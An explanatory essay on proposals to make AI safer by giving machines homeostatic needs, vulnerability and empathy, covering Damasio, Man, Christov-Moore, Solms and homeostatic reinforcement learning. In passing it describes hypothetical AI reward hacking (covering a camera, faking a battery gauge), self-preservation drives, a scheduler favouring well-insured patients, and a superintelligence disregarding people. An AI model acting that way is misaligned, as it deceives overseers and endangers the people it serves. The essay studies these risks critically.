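# Homeostatic and feeling machines as a proposed route to empathic and safe AI

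## What is the idea, and what does it assume?

Homeostatic machines are robots or software agents that, like living bodies, must keep some of their internal states, such as stored energy or temperature, within certain limits to go on working. Very few such machines exist, and some neuroscientists and AI researchers want to build more, partly to make machines more durable. They also argue that a machine that can come to harm might acquire something like feelings, and that a machine with feelings could respond to people's feelings and would then be less likely to hurt them. Man and Damasio (2019) set out the modern version of the proposal in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, and Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) recast it as a matter of AI safety.

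People readily describe a thermostat, a chess program and a hungry dog as pursuing goals, but only the dog has anything at stake. The thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below, say, 20 °C. If the boiler breaks and the room freezes, the people in it suffer, but the thermostat keeps working as before. The chess program searches for moves that lead to checkmate, and when it loses, it starts the next game in the same condition. Without food, the dog weakens and becomes worse at finding food, and if this goes on for long enough, it dies. Man and Damasio make a similar point when they object to the habit of defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, because it leaves open "whose goals?"

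### The terms

Homeostasis is regulation that keeps a system's internal states within the range it needs to keep functioning. Sweating on a hot day is an example. The preferred value of a regulated state is called its set point. For human core temperature, the set point is a narrow band rather than a single value. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 36.5 to 37.5 °C. The band can shift, as it does in a fever. Interoception is sensing the state of one's own body, such as noticing that one's bladder is full.

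Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, use "vulnerability" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean a loop in which damage to an agent's internal states also reduces its ability to repair them. A robot vacuum cleaner is vulnerable in this sense if its motors and sensors weaken as its battery drains, making it harder to reach its charging dock. One that runs at full strength until its battery is flat is hardly vulnerable.

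Affect covers states that are good or bad for the one who has them, such as hunger, pain and relief. Feeling is affect that its owner consciously experiences. In ordinary life, affect often goes unfelt. Solms and colleagues give the example of a lecturer whose bladder fills throughout a long talk but who feels the need to urinate only at the end, when it can be acted on, unless it becomes acute sooner. The need for air also goes mostly unfelt, but it becomes a desperate feeling in a room full of smoke. Usage varies. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* defines feeling as conscious, whereas Man and Damasio write of "equivalents to feeling" in machines, a phrase that leaves open whether consciousness is involved. Philosophers and scientists dispute whether a machine could have conscious feelings.

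Cognitive empathy is knowing what state another person is in without being moved by it, as when a poker player reads fear on an opponent's face and raises the bet. Affective empathy is a change in one's own state caused by another's, such as wincing at the sight of someone's finger caught in a door. A person can have a good deal of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, and *Scales and Hedges in a Logic with Analogous Semantics* (2022) cites work that describes psychopathy this way.

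A person moved by another's suffering may respond with personal distress or with concern. Personal distress is discomfort at the other's suffering, which can be relieved by escaping as well as by helping. A train passenger upset by a crying child can relieve it by moving to the next carriage. Concern is motivation to improve the other's condition for that other's sake, so a passenger who felt it would still want to know, after moving, whether anybody had found the child's mother. Authors do not always distinguish the two. Yoshida and Man open their paper by describing personal distress as what makes people feel compelled to help, and some psychologists include both compassion and distress in affective empathy itself. The difference matters to designers because a machine with only personal distress could relieve it by switching off its camera instead of helping.

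Alignment is the fit between what an AI system pursues and what the people it affects want or need. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward whenever its camera detects no dirt, and it learns to cover the camera. The robot is misaligned, even though it does what its reward encourages.

### Where the idea comes from

Walter Cannon, a physiologist at Harvard, coined the word "homeostasis" in the 1920s and made it widely known in *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932). He used it for the way a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and acidity fairly steady while conditions outside it change. The French physiologist Claude Bernard had already written about the constancy of the body's "internal environment" in the mid-nineteenth century.

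W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built the principle into a device he called the homeostat, which he finished in March 1948 at Barnwood House Hospital. It consisted of four linked units from Royal Air Force bomb-control equipment, each with a pivoting magnet on top, and the position of each magnet affected the current in all the units. The device was designed to keep the magnets near their central positions. If a disturbance pushed a magnet too far and the existing connections could not bring it back, switches changed the connections at random until a new arrangement, which Ashby had not programmed, brought it back.

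Man and Damasio include a picture of the homeostat in their paper, but it was not vulnerable by the definition above. A magnet at the far end of its travel did not damage the switches that had to bring it back, so the homeostat could fail for hours without becoming less able to correct itself. Yoshida and Man also call their simulated agents homeostats, but add the word "vulnerable".

The third ancestor of the idea is the American philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn", which he meant to explain why they failed to understand ordinary language. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, interprets the remark to mean that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense of that self being diminished or enlarged by what happens to it. This matters for understanding language because a reader who had never had anything to lose would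 miss the point of many stories.

Solms and colleagues apply Haugeland's phrase to their own simple agent, which has to meet three separate needs in a virtual world to continue. They contrast it with a large language model, whose wrong answers don't affect its survival. They use the phrase more loosely than Haugeland did. In Pagondiotis's 2006 interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland applied it to scientists who cannot leave a conflict between theory and observation alone, and he tied it to commitment and to taking responsibility for what one values. He added that he was quite confident that computational machines are incapable of this. A dog guards its energy reserves without taking responsibility for what it values, so a machine with bodily needs would have, at most, part of what Haugeland thought was missing.

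### Five premises

The argument for feeling machines is spread across several papers that emphasize different parts of it. Its steps, in order, are as follows.

1. A system with no needs cares about nothing.
2. Real vulnerability gives a system needs.
3. Regulating those needs yields feeling, or a working equivalent of feeling.
4. Designers can make a being that feels its own states share the states of others.
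5. Shared states restrain the machine from harming humans.

Premise 1 is a claim about what caring is. It is more philosophical than empirical, and ethics is the nearest of the three fields because the premise concerns what it takes for anything to matter to anyone. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, an account of the 2019 paper, gives a simple version, in which a robot has nothing of its own to regulate and no use for feelings as long as people keep its wires connected and its current steady. But the premise uses "care" in the sense that an animal cares about food, while the conclusion uses it in the sense that a nurse cares for a patient, so a later step has to connect the two. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this gap. After deriving a drive for self-preservation,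 the paper says that it remains to explain why the drive should extend beyond the self.

Premise 2 is about engineering, and most of its difficulty comes from the word "real". In ordinary reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from rewards, an agent that "dies" goes back to the start and tries again. Christov-Moore and colleagues instead want a mortal agent that can enter a terminal state, which none of its actions can get it out of and from which nobody restarts it. They measure the agent's vulnerability by how much changes to its sensors, its motors or its rule for choosing actions make that state more likely. Death is the extreme case of a change that can't be undone, a kind of change they illustrate by contrasting smashing a glass jar with taking off its lid.

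It is less clear whether a number in a simulation can ever count as a real need. Christov-Moore and colleagues consider simulated wear and energy loss a reasonable way to study the question. Solms and colleagues, whose agent exists only in software, put the word "survival" in quotation marks when they write about the agent.

On its stronger reading, premise 3 is about consciousness. Damasio holds something close to this reading. He told an interviewer, in Science News' *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, that conscious robots would need "a bit of vulnerability", and that a computer able to sense deviations in its own regulated states would be on the way to having feelings. Solms and colleagues likewise think it should be possible to engineer a system that feels. On the weaker reading, a "working equivalent" is an internal signal that registers how well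 or badly things are going for the system and changes its behaviour accordingly. This is an engineering claim that far fewer people would object to. It matters which reading an author has defended, because evidence for the signal is easy to mistake for evidence of the experience.

Premise 4 concerns engineering. Man and Damasio speak of an "obligatory link" between a robot's feelings and those of others, meaning one that the robot could not ignore even when that would be convenient. Cognitive empathy alone would not satisfy this premise, since the poker player can read other people's feelings without sharing them.

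Premise 5 involves ethics most directly. Researchers can test part of it, namely whether a machine whose states follow those of nearby people does them less harm. But experiments can't determine what counts as harm, how the machine should weigh two people's conflicting interests, or whether it should spare a patient the pain of a necessary injection.

### Which premises depend on which

A reader can accept some of the premises and reject others, as several researchers in effect do, although the numbering makes each one seem to depend on the one before.

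One can accept premise 2 and reject premise 3. A roboticist may agree that a machine with a failing battery and joints that wear out has needs, build it to look after them, and regard the result as a sturdier robot with no inner life. Even Solms and colleagues do not think regulation is enough for feeling. On their account, an organism with several needs feels only the one it is currently prioritizing, and only when it is uncertain how to meet that need. It handles the rest by routine. A machine with a single need and a fixed routine for meeting it would therefore satisfy premise 2 but, on their account, feel nothing.

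One can also accept premise 4 without premise 3 if we replace "a being that feels its own states" with "a system that regulates its own states". Yoshida and Man work with this version. In their simulations, an agent reliably shared food only when its partner's energy shortage counted as part of its own. Being able to observe the shortage was not enough. They call this affective empathy, or more cautiously an "empathy-like mechanism", and their results do not depend on whether the agents feel anything.

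Someone could also accept the early premises and doubt the later ones. A solitary predator presumably feels its own hunger but is unmoved by its prey's terror, so the first three premises could all be true of a creature that shares no other creature's states. Accepting premise 4 for two simulated agents with one energy level each also doesn't commit anyone to premise 5, which concerns humans, whose states no machine can read as a single number.

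Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) describe a route that does not require premises 3 and 4. If an agent's future options depend on others remaining able to act, protecting them is a good strategy, whether or not the agent takes on any of their states. They suggest that such an agent may come to treat reliable partners almost as extensions of itself. At first, the agent helps others for its own sake, so this falls short of concern as defined above. They also list the direct coupling of one agent's internal states to another's distress as a separate mechanism.

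Together, the five premises support the claim that vulnerable machines could be safer. A reader could accept them all and still see no need to build such a machine, because a system that cares about nothing might behave safely if its makers trained it well or kept it under close control. In 2023, Christov-Moore and colleagues made the stronger claim that vulnerable, fully empathic AI is necessary, arguing that current work on artificial empathy overlooks affect and so promotes sociopathic behaviour. This claim also requires evidence that the alternatives fail.

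## Who proposes this, and what does each of them claim?

Supporters of feeling machines want them for different reasons, not all related to safety. In 2019, Man and Damasio, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, mainly wanted more adaptable robots and a new way to study feeling. In 2023, they and eight co-authors argued that people need such machines for protection. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, is trying to build an agent with feelings, but he expects it to advance science and does not claim it would make anyone safer.

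### A robot with a goal of its own

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio propose giving machines a "meta-goal of self-preservation". An ordinary factory robot pursues only its owner's goals. If it drops a crate on its own arm, the owner loses a robot arm and a delivery, but the robot loses nothing it was trying to keep. With the meta-goal, the robot would still carry crates, but it would judge each way of carrying them partly by the effect on its own condition.

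Man and Damasio expect robots that try to survive to be more adaptable. Programmers can't write a rule for every situation, and such a robot might find solutions its programmers had not thought of. Science News quotes their expectation that basic "goals and values would be organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed". But an office robot that tends to overheat might discover that it runs better with the fire door propped open, which would endanger everyone in the building. If robots discover their own values, their makers don't choose all of those values, so Man and Damasio need a separate argument for safety.

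Soft robotics, which makes robots from flexible and stretchable materials, would provide a body that can be harmed. A cut too small to damage a steel arm could threaten the parts beneath a soft skin, and a robot with sensors in that skin could detect the cut and start a repair. But softness alone does not make a robot vulnerable in Yoshida and Man's sense, because if the cut skin plays no part in repairs, the robot can mend itself as well as before.

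Man and Damasio want robots to use deep learning to connect events around them with changes inside them, much as neural networks can learn which lip movements go with which speech sounds. A robot might learn that sunlight through a certain window goes with a rise in its own temperature, and move into the shade before it overheats.

Man and Damasio list three expected results: equivalents to feeling, better functioning across a range of environments, and a platform for investigating consciousness, intelligence and feeling. They don't list human safety. They write only that machines "might" acquire a means of evaluating their behaviour "akin to" feeling. They are bolder about intelligence, regarding high-level thought as an outgrowth of resources that first served homeostasis, and they hope that a need to survive would improve a robot's thinking. If they are right, a robot that tries to preserve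 itself would also become better at doing so, which makes it more important to know how it would treat people.

### "Feel good" and "Feel empathy"

According to Science News, Man and Damasio suggest that a highly intelligent robot with feelings would not be dangerous provided it also had empathy, and they offer two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy".

They describe this empathy in two ways, which would require different machines. In one passage, the robot only has to "know about the feelings of others", which is cognitive empathy, and a torturer has that too. In another, they call for an "obligatory link" between the robot's feelings and other people's, which is closer to affective empathy, and predict that ethical and sociable behaviour would result. The prediction assumes a robot "already capable of genuine feeling", which is more than the "equivalents to feeling" in their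 list of results. Someone could therefore build everything on the list without meeting the condition for ethical behaviour.

The two rules also leave open what happens when they conflict. In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots must protect humans, obey them and protect themselves, and self-protection comes last. Suppose a care robot with an almost flat battery hears a patient fall. Under Asimov's laws, it would go to the patient. Under Man and Damasio's rules, its choice would depend on whether the patient's pain or its own low battery made it feel worse, and neither rule settles that. The rules also don't require the robot to obey anyone.

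Man and Damasio cite Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves even if nobody had designed them to. Omohundro considered this tendency a hazard, but Man and Damasio would build it in on purpose and rely on empathy to keep it harmless.

### What Damasio and Man patented

Damasio and Man applied for a US patent on their design in March 2021. The patent, *Machines with feeling analogues* (2024), is number 12,118,449, dated 15 October 2024, and belongs to USC. The published application, *Design of Machines with Feeling Analogues* (2021), contains 20 claims, the numbered statements of what the inventors want to protect. Applicants often amend their claims before a patent is granted, so the final ones may be narrower.

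The main claim covers a machine with a soft or flexible housing, sensors for the housing's condition and for the surroundings, and actuators such as wheels or arms. A neural network takes in both kinds of sensor data. Later claims add a "homeostasis level", an estimate of the housing's condition and of how the surroundings are likely to affect it. The machine can respond by correcting the housing's condition or by starting, stopping or changing a task. In one claim, the housing may include organic tissue.

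The inventors give the example of a robot travelling past obstacles. If its housing is intact, it can carry straight on, because a knock would do little harm. If earlier knocks have torn the housing, it changes its route to avoid another. They also describe a software version in which a network sorts images of handwritten zeros and ones for a simulated organism, whose internal state depends on how the network reads them. Accepting either digit raises the organism's energy, but a zero calms its nervous system and a one excites it.

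None of the patent's 20 claims mentions feeling, empathy or the states of other beings. The design treats people only as part of the surroundings. The robot would steer around a toddler for the same reason it steers around a table, to avoid tearing its housing. As filed, the claims cover the self-protective half of the 2019 proposal and leave out the empathy that was supposed to make it safe. The patent is weak evidence that the design works, since US law does not generally require inventors to have built what they patent.

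### Empathy as a requirement

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, made human safety the main reason for building vulnerable machines. Man and Damasio are among the ten authors, so the paper develops their earlier view and is not independent support for it. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that as AI grows more powerful, it risks making harmful decisions that nobody can reverse, and that designers must give machines empathy to prevent this. In their view, recognizing emotions or acting sympathetically is not enough, because a machine could do both without affect.

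Their emphasis on irreversible decisions explains why they want a restraint inside the machine. If a hospital robot gives a patient a fatal dose, the harm can't be undone, so any safeguard has to work beforehand. Empathy might prevent the dose, but so might a locked medicine cabinet or a rule that a nurse must approve each dose, and the irreversibility of the harm is not a reason to prefer empathy to either of them.

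Man and Damasio (2019) predicted that an obligatory link between a robot's feelings and people's feelings would be enough to make the robot behave ethically. Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) instead claimed that vulnerable, fully empathic AI is necessary to protect human welfare. A robot that shared people's feelings and still treated them cruelly would refute the 2019 prediction but not the 2023 claim, because something can be necessary without being enough. An AI system without affect that reliably protected people would refute the 2023 claim.

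### Damasio's proposal in 2026

In January 2026 USC published Crable's account of the work, *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* The article compares AI systems that perform sympathy with human sociopaths, who learn to react to other people's emotions without sharing them. Crable adds that AI lacks even the fear of consequences that restrains some sociopaths. We would need separate evidence to know whether the comparison predicts how machines will behave.

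Some of the evidence in the article comes from Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at USC who studies how easily chatbots take on the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. A little prompting was enough, and the chatbots often developed darker traits than she had asked for. When she gave them strongly prosocial prompts, they became roughly neutral and not especially empathetic. This is reason to doubt that prompting alone can make a chatbot kind. But Lulla did not compare the chatbots with a vulnerable machine, so we can't tell from her results whether vulnerability would work better.

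Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must not only work out what other people feel but also plan and act "as if" whatever helps or harms them were happening to the machine itself. The "as if" makes this less demanding than the "genuine feeling" of 2019. A self-driving car's program could meet at least part of the requirement by weighting an injury to a pedestrian as heavily as the destruction of the car, and few people would think the program felt anything.

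In Crable's description, programmers would make an AI system vulnerable by having it treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance. Undesired actions would upset the balance, and good actions would stabilize it. Crable reports that Damasio recently received a US patent for his idea, probably the 2024 patent. In the patent application, however, the homeostasis level depends on a robot's physical condition, so a bad action changes the level only if it damages the robot.

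This difference matters in Crable's own example, a program that schedules surgery and might begin to favour patients whose insurance pays more over those who are most ill. Favouring them would not wear out the computer or drain its power, so it would harm the program's "health" only if a programmer had decided in advance to count it as damage. The health variable would then work much like an ordinary reward, and the program's makers would still have to foresee what could go wrong. Jonas Kaplan, a USC psychologist and a co-author of the 2023 paper, says in the same article that a flexible model will be able to do harmful things that its designers did not anticipate.

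An empathic link is supposed to avoid this problem by letting the patients' suffering affect the variable directly. But the scheduling program would have to detect the suffering of people who are waiting at home, when its only information about them is their entries in a database.

### Consciousness and good behaviour

*Antonio Damasio* (2026), a biography on USC Dornsife's website, lists "a new generation of vulnerable robots" among the subjects of his recent work. His book *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness* came out in the United States in September 2026. In a Nautilus interview that month, *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he repeated his view that consciousness comes from feelings about the state of the body.

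The interviewer asked whether a body could make AI vulnerable enough to become conscious. Damasio replied that AI could develop consciousness, though of a different kind from ours. He granted that a robot is vulnerable because someone can disconnect it or destroy it with an axe, but said that a human body is born, grows, declines and dies, whereas a robot keeps working in the same way as long as it has electricity. When the interviewer asked whether engineers could program a humanoid robot to decay, Damasio said this was possible but that "nobody knows enough about robots". A walking robot with a replaceable battery may have a body and still lack most of the vulnerability he considers important.

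He told Nautilus that consciousness "empowers you to behave well or badly", and that a conscious person can be very kind or very mean. But he claimed that people need consciousness to care about others, because without it they could not know whether they cared. It also lets people recognize that others suffer much as they do. What they do with that knowledge depends partly on their education and the examples they have seen. He considers empathy natural, but thinks people choose how far to cultivate it.

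Damasio was talking about people here, and he did not withdraw his earlier prediction about robots. The two views are compatible, but together they depend mostly on the obligatory link between the robot's own feelings and other people's. A man who feels his own pain vividly can still walk past an injured stranger, whereas Damasio's robot would at least have to feel something of the stranger's pain. It would have to share other people's feelings more reliably than people do, so human behaviour is only a rough guide to how it would act.

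### Why Solms expects no safety benefit

Like Damasio, Solms thinks that feeling arises from the regulation of needs, but he has different reasons for building a machine. He explained them in September 2025 on a podcast of the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM, *Mark Solms*, 2025). He follows the physicist Richard Feynman, who said he did not understand what he could not create. If Solms has found the mechanism that produces feeling, engineers should be able to reproduce it, and if they can't, his theory is wrong. He said he would be very disappointed if his simple agent had not passed some agreed tests of feeling within three to five years.

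Calum Chace, one of the hosts, asked what benefits conscious agents might bring. Solms named scientific understanding and found it hard to think of any others. He thought putting such an agent to work sounded like slavery, and he asked, "Why should it do anything for you?" Designers who hope to build a caring machine need to answer this question, because an agent that works only to meet its own needs has no reason to meet anyone else's.

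Solms thinks the danger that conscious machines will get rid of humans is remote, and he said that his own agent is less intelligent than a zebrafish. But he accepted that once someone has built a simple agent with feelings, others could make the same design much more intelligent, which could be dangerous. He recalled that bioethicists at his university were "terrified" when he presented the project to them about two years before the interview. He also worried that the agents might suffer. He proposes regulation to address these dangers. He also thinks that someone will build conscious machines if it is possible, and that it is better for scientists without commercial aims to do it first. He trusts his own ethical judgment, though he admitted that this might not persuade anyone else.

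Chace then suggested that conscious machines might have a much larger benefit. He expects people to create superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, probably within a few decades. He thought a conscious superintelligence would be more likely to feel empathy for people and spare them, because it would understand what they mean when they say they feel pain or fear. He did not think this was guaranteed, since it might understand people perfectly well and still decide they were unimportant.

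Solms did not find the argument silly, but he answered it with "look at us". Humans, he said, are the most intelligent creatures he knows of, and they endanger one another, other living things and the planet. Chace replied that humans are unusually peaceful, since millions live close together in cities and walk past strangers without attacking them, whereas chimpanzees often attack outsiders. Solms answered that greater intelligence has brought both better and worse behaviour, including weapons of mass destruction, and that he saw no intrinsic connection between intelligence and empathy.

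This does not quite answer Chace, whose argument was about consciousness. Humans are both conscious and highly intelligent, so their behaviour alone can't show which of the two makes them kinder or more dangerous. Chace's own example of chimpanzees is a bigger problem for his argument, because they are probably conscious too. Damasio told Nautilus that all mammals are. If chimpanzees are conscious and still attack strangers, something other than consciousness must explain why people in cities mostly don't.

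Peace between strangers in a city is also a poor comparison for superintelligence, the case that worries Chace. A superintelligence would be a different kind of being from humans and much more powerful, so it would relate to them more as humans relate to other animals. People understand that pigs can suffer, and many feel sorry for them, but farmers still keep pigs in cramped sheds and most people eat pork. Chace conceded that humans damage all the other animals on the planet.

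### The positions compared

The table gives each position in its author's own terms. Feeling has a different role in each, and the claimed benefit ranges from ethical behaviour to none.

| Author | What they would build | Must it feel? | Claimed safety benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man and Damasio (2019) | A soft robot that monitors and protects its own condition | "Equivalents to feeling" for the robot itself; "genuine feeling" for the prediction about ethics | Ethical and sociable behaviour, if an obligatory link connects its feelings with other people's |
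| *Design of Machines with Feeling Analogues* (2021 patent application) | A soft machine that changes its tasks to suit its own condition | The claims do not mention feeling | None in the claims |
| Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) | Vulnerable, fully empathic AI and robots | It needs affect; the abstract does not mention consciousness | Prevents sociopathic robots and protects human welfare; the authors call it necessary |
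| Damasio in 2026, to Crable and Nautilus | AI that guards its own "health" and plans as if harm to others were harm to itself | Not for acting "as if"; yes for caring | Avoids sociopath-like behaviour, though consciousness alone does not make anyone good |
| Solms in 2025, to PRISM | A simple agent with several needs | Yes, since feeling is what he wants to explain | None; greater intelligence could make the design dangerous |
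| Chace in 2025, on PRISM's podcast | If superintelligence is coming anyway, a conscious one | Yes | More likely to empathize with people and spare them, without any guarantee |

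## How is a machine given needs?

The best-developed way to give a machine needs is to change how it earns rewards in reinforcement learning, where an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to maximize its total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. The designer can reward anything. A robot vacuum cleaner might earn a point for each gram of dust it collects, regardless of its battery level.

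Animals have no designer to assign their rewards, so a theory of animal learning has to explain what makes food or warmth rewarding. The computational neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed an explanation in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011). It builds on the psychologist Clark Hull's idea, from the 1940s, that a need creates a drive and whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. Their 2014 paper, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out the mathematics more fully and tested the theory in simulations.

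The agent has one or more internal states, such as energy and water, and each has a set point. The drive, D, is a number that is lowest when every state is at its set point and grows as the states move away. The reward for an action is the amount by which D falls:

reward = β × (D now − D next)

Here β (beta) is a positive constant that only sets the scale. If an action makes D rise, the reward is negative.

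The agent has to learn for itself where food is and how to reach it. But people choose the internal states, the set points and the formula for D, so they decide which conditions are worth maintaining. This limits how far the agent can discover its own basic values, as Man and Damasio hoped machines would.

### A worked example

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses a simple version of the formula for agents with a single energy level, s. The set point is 0, D is s², β is 100, and a meal raises s by 0.1. The table shows the reward for a meal at four energy levels, ignoring the small amount of energy the agent uses at every step.

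| Energy before the meal | Energy after | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 9 |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 5 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | −1 |

A meal earns the agent nine times as much reward when its energy is at −0.5 as at −0.1, and eating at the set point loses it a point. The agent therefore stops eating when it is full, although nobody wrote a rule for stopping. The immediate reward for eating is positive only when energy is below −0.05, half a meal short of the set point. In one of Yoshida and Man's simulations, agents lose 0.003 of energy per step, so an agent needs a meal about every 33 steps to stay near its set point.

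An agent that earns one point per meal, however full it is, has no reason to stop eating. If both agents start at 0 and eat ten more meals, the first gains 10 points and the homeostatic agent loses 100. Some writers on AI safety see promise in goals that can be satisfied, for example in the forum post *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. But the formula limits only how much energy the agent tries to have. A full agent may still gain by guarding a food store, because it will be hungry again later.

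### Several needs at once

With two needs, the agent's priorities shift as its states change. Suppose D is the sum of the squared gaps for energy and water, and a meal or a drink closes the relevant gap by 0.1. An agent with energy at −0.5 and water at −0.2 earns 9 by eating and 3 by drinking. After three meals, its energy is also at −0.2, and it earns the same by eating or drinking. If it eats again, drinking becomes the better choice.

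Keramati and Gutkin's general formula allows for any number of needs:

D = (|gap 1|ⁿ + |gap 2|ⁿ + … + |gap N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Each gap is the distance between an internal state and its set point. When n and m are both 2, D is the straight-line distance from the set point, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, which swaps the letters n and m. The example with squared gaps has n = 2 and m = 1.

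Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with n larger than m and m larger than 1. Because n is larger than m, a meal of a given size gives more reward the hungrier the agent is. This also makes the agent averse to risk, as the worked example shows. At −0.5, a guaranteed meal gives a reward of 9. A coin toss between a double meal and nothing gives either 16 or 0, an average of 8, so the agent does better with the guaranteed meal even though both options provide the same amount of food on average.

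When m is greater than 1, one need can reduce the value of satisfying another. Suppose n = 4 and m = 2, with β still at 100, and a drink narrows the water gap from 0.3 to 0.2. The drink earns a reward of 5 if the agent is not hungry, but only about 0.9 if it also has an energy gap of 0.6. With m = 1, hunger would not change the reward. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar interactions between needs in animals, such as a calcium shortage reducing the appetite for phosphorus and hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

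### Acting before the need arises

A learning agent can act before its temperature drops, because it counts future rewards as well as the next one, whereas a thermostat reacts only once the room is cold. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an experiment in which animals received the same signal each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals got the signal but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent could either start a warming response at the signal or do nothing. It learned to start the response, because this kept its temperature closer to the set point over the day.

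Keramati and Gutkin also proved that, if the agent discounts the future, collecting the most reward and staying closest to the set points are the same objective. The reason is easiest to see with β = 1 and a constant discount factor γ (gamma). When we add up the discounted rewards, most of the terms combine, leaving

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, its starting drive, so it can raise the total only by keeping its later drives low. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the second part becomes zero. An agent that nearly starved for a month and then recovered would get the same total as one that ate regularly and ended in the same state.

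Under the same formula, if a simulation simply stops when the agent dies, dying is exactly as bad for the agent as staying forever at the drive level it had at that moment. A designer who wants death to count as worse than lasting hunger must add a separate penalty.

An agent also has to learn to avoid lethal states without visiting them. In another simulation, Keramati and Gutkin started an agent 30 units from its set point and let it move one unit up or down on each trial. In a million trials, it never got more than 40 units away. Among 100,000 agents followed for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. But these agents could change their internal state at will. A robot in a room without a charger can't recharge, so the result is weak evidence about whether a real robot would learn safely.

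A reviewer of the 2014 eLife paper objected that obesity and drug-taking clearly don't serve homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin's theory can explain some overeating as a mistake. They suggest that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a food will reduce a need, before digestion has any effect. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount of water delivered straight to the stomach. On this view, saccharin is attractive because its sweetness leads the brain to expect calories that never arrive.

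A robot could make the same kind of mistake. Its reward depends on its sensor readings, so if it found a way to make its battery gauge read "full", it would earn reward even as its battery ran out.

### What makes a need a vulnerability

The agent in the table has a need, but nothing in the table makes it vulnerable, since it can find and eat food just as well at −0.5 as at 0. Vulnerability in Yoshida and Man's sense requires that the internal state also affect the agent's ability to correct that state. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent can't move once its energy drops below −0.7, so it can no longer fetch food, and the simulation ends if its energy falls below −1. This version of the loop is crude because low energy doesn't impair movement at all until it crosses the −0.7 threshold.

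The loop can also be gradual, as in a robot vacuum cleaner whose motors weaken as its battery drains. Suppose its speed falls in proportion to its charge while its electronics draw power at a steady rate. At half charge, the trip to its charger takes at least twice as long and uses at least twice as much energy as at full charge, with only half as much energy left in the battery. The robot can become unable to reach its charger well before the battery is empty, so it has to learn to turn back early.

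A "health" variable of the kind Crable describes need not involve any such loop. If a chatbot lost 10 points of "health" whenever it insulted a user, it might well learn to be polite. But if its health fell to 10 out of 100, its ability to write fluently and politely would not change.

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) similarly criticized earlier neural networks, whose designers had them regulate "arbitrary values that were labeled 'homeostatic'". Changes in those values did not affect how well the networks worked.

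### A network that sets its own learning rate

Man, Damasio and Neven tried to build the loop into a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. They made the network's learning rate its vulnerable internal state. The learning rate determines how strongly each new example changes the network. If it is too low, the network adapts slowly, and if it is too high, each new example overwrites too much of what the network has learned.

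In this set-up, the digits 0 to 4 lower the network's learning rate and the digits 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, for example after every 100 images, the network accepts or rejects the current digit's effect. If it reads the digit as a 7, it tests two copies of itself on the images it has just seen, one at the present learning rate and one at a slightly higher rate. If the copy with the higher rate classifies more of those images correctly, the network accepts the digit's effect and adopts that rate.

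Man and colleagues then made the task unstable by repeatedly picking two digits at random and swapping their labels. For example, every image of a 0 might now count as a "nine" and every 9 as a "zero". Researchers call this concept shift, because the images stay the same while the right answers change. A real example is a recommendation program whose users suddenly stop wanting travel advertisements at the start of a pandemic. If one of the two swapped digits had raised the network's learning rate and the other had lowered it, the swap also reversed those effects.

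Man and colleagues compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate varied at random, running each 20 times. When the labels never changed, the constant-rate network was the most accurate, and the homeostatic one was only slightly worse at up to about ten label swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one for every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits, while the homeostatic network kept improving. They found the same pattern with pictures of clothing. When stable and unstable periods alternated, the homeostatic network raised its learning rate quickly in the unstable periods but was slow to lower it afterwards, which may have reduced its accuracy in later stable periods.

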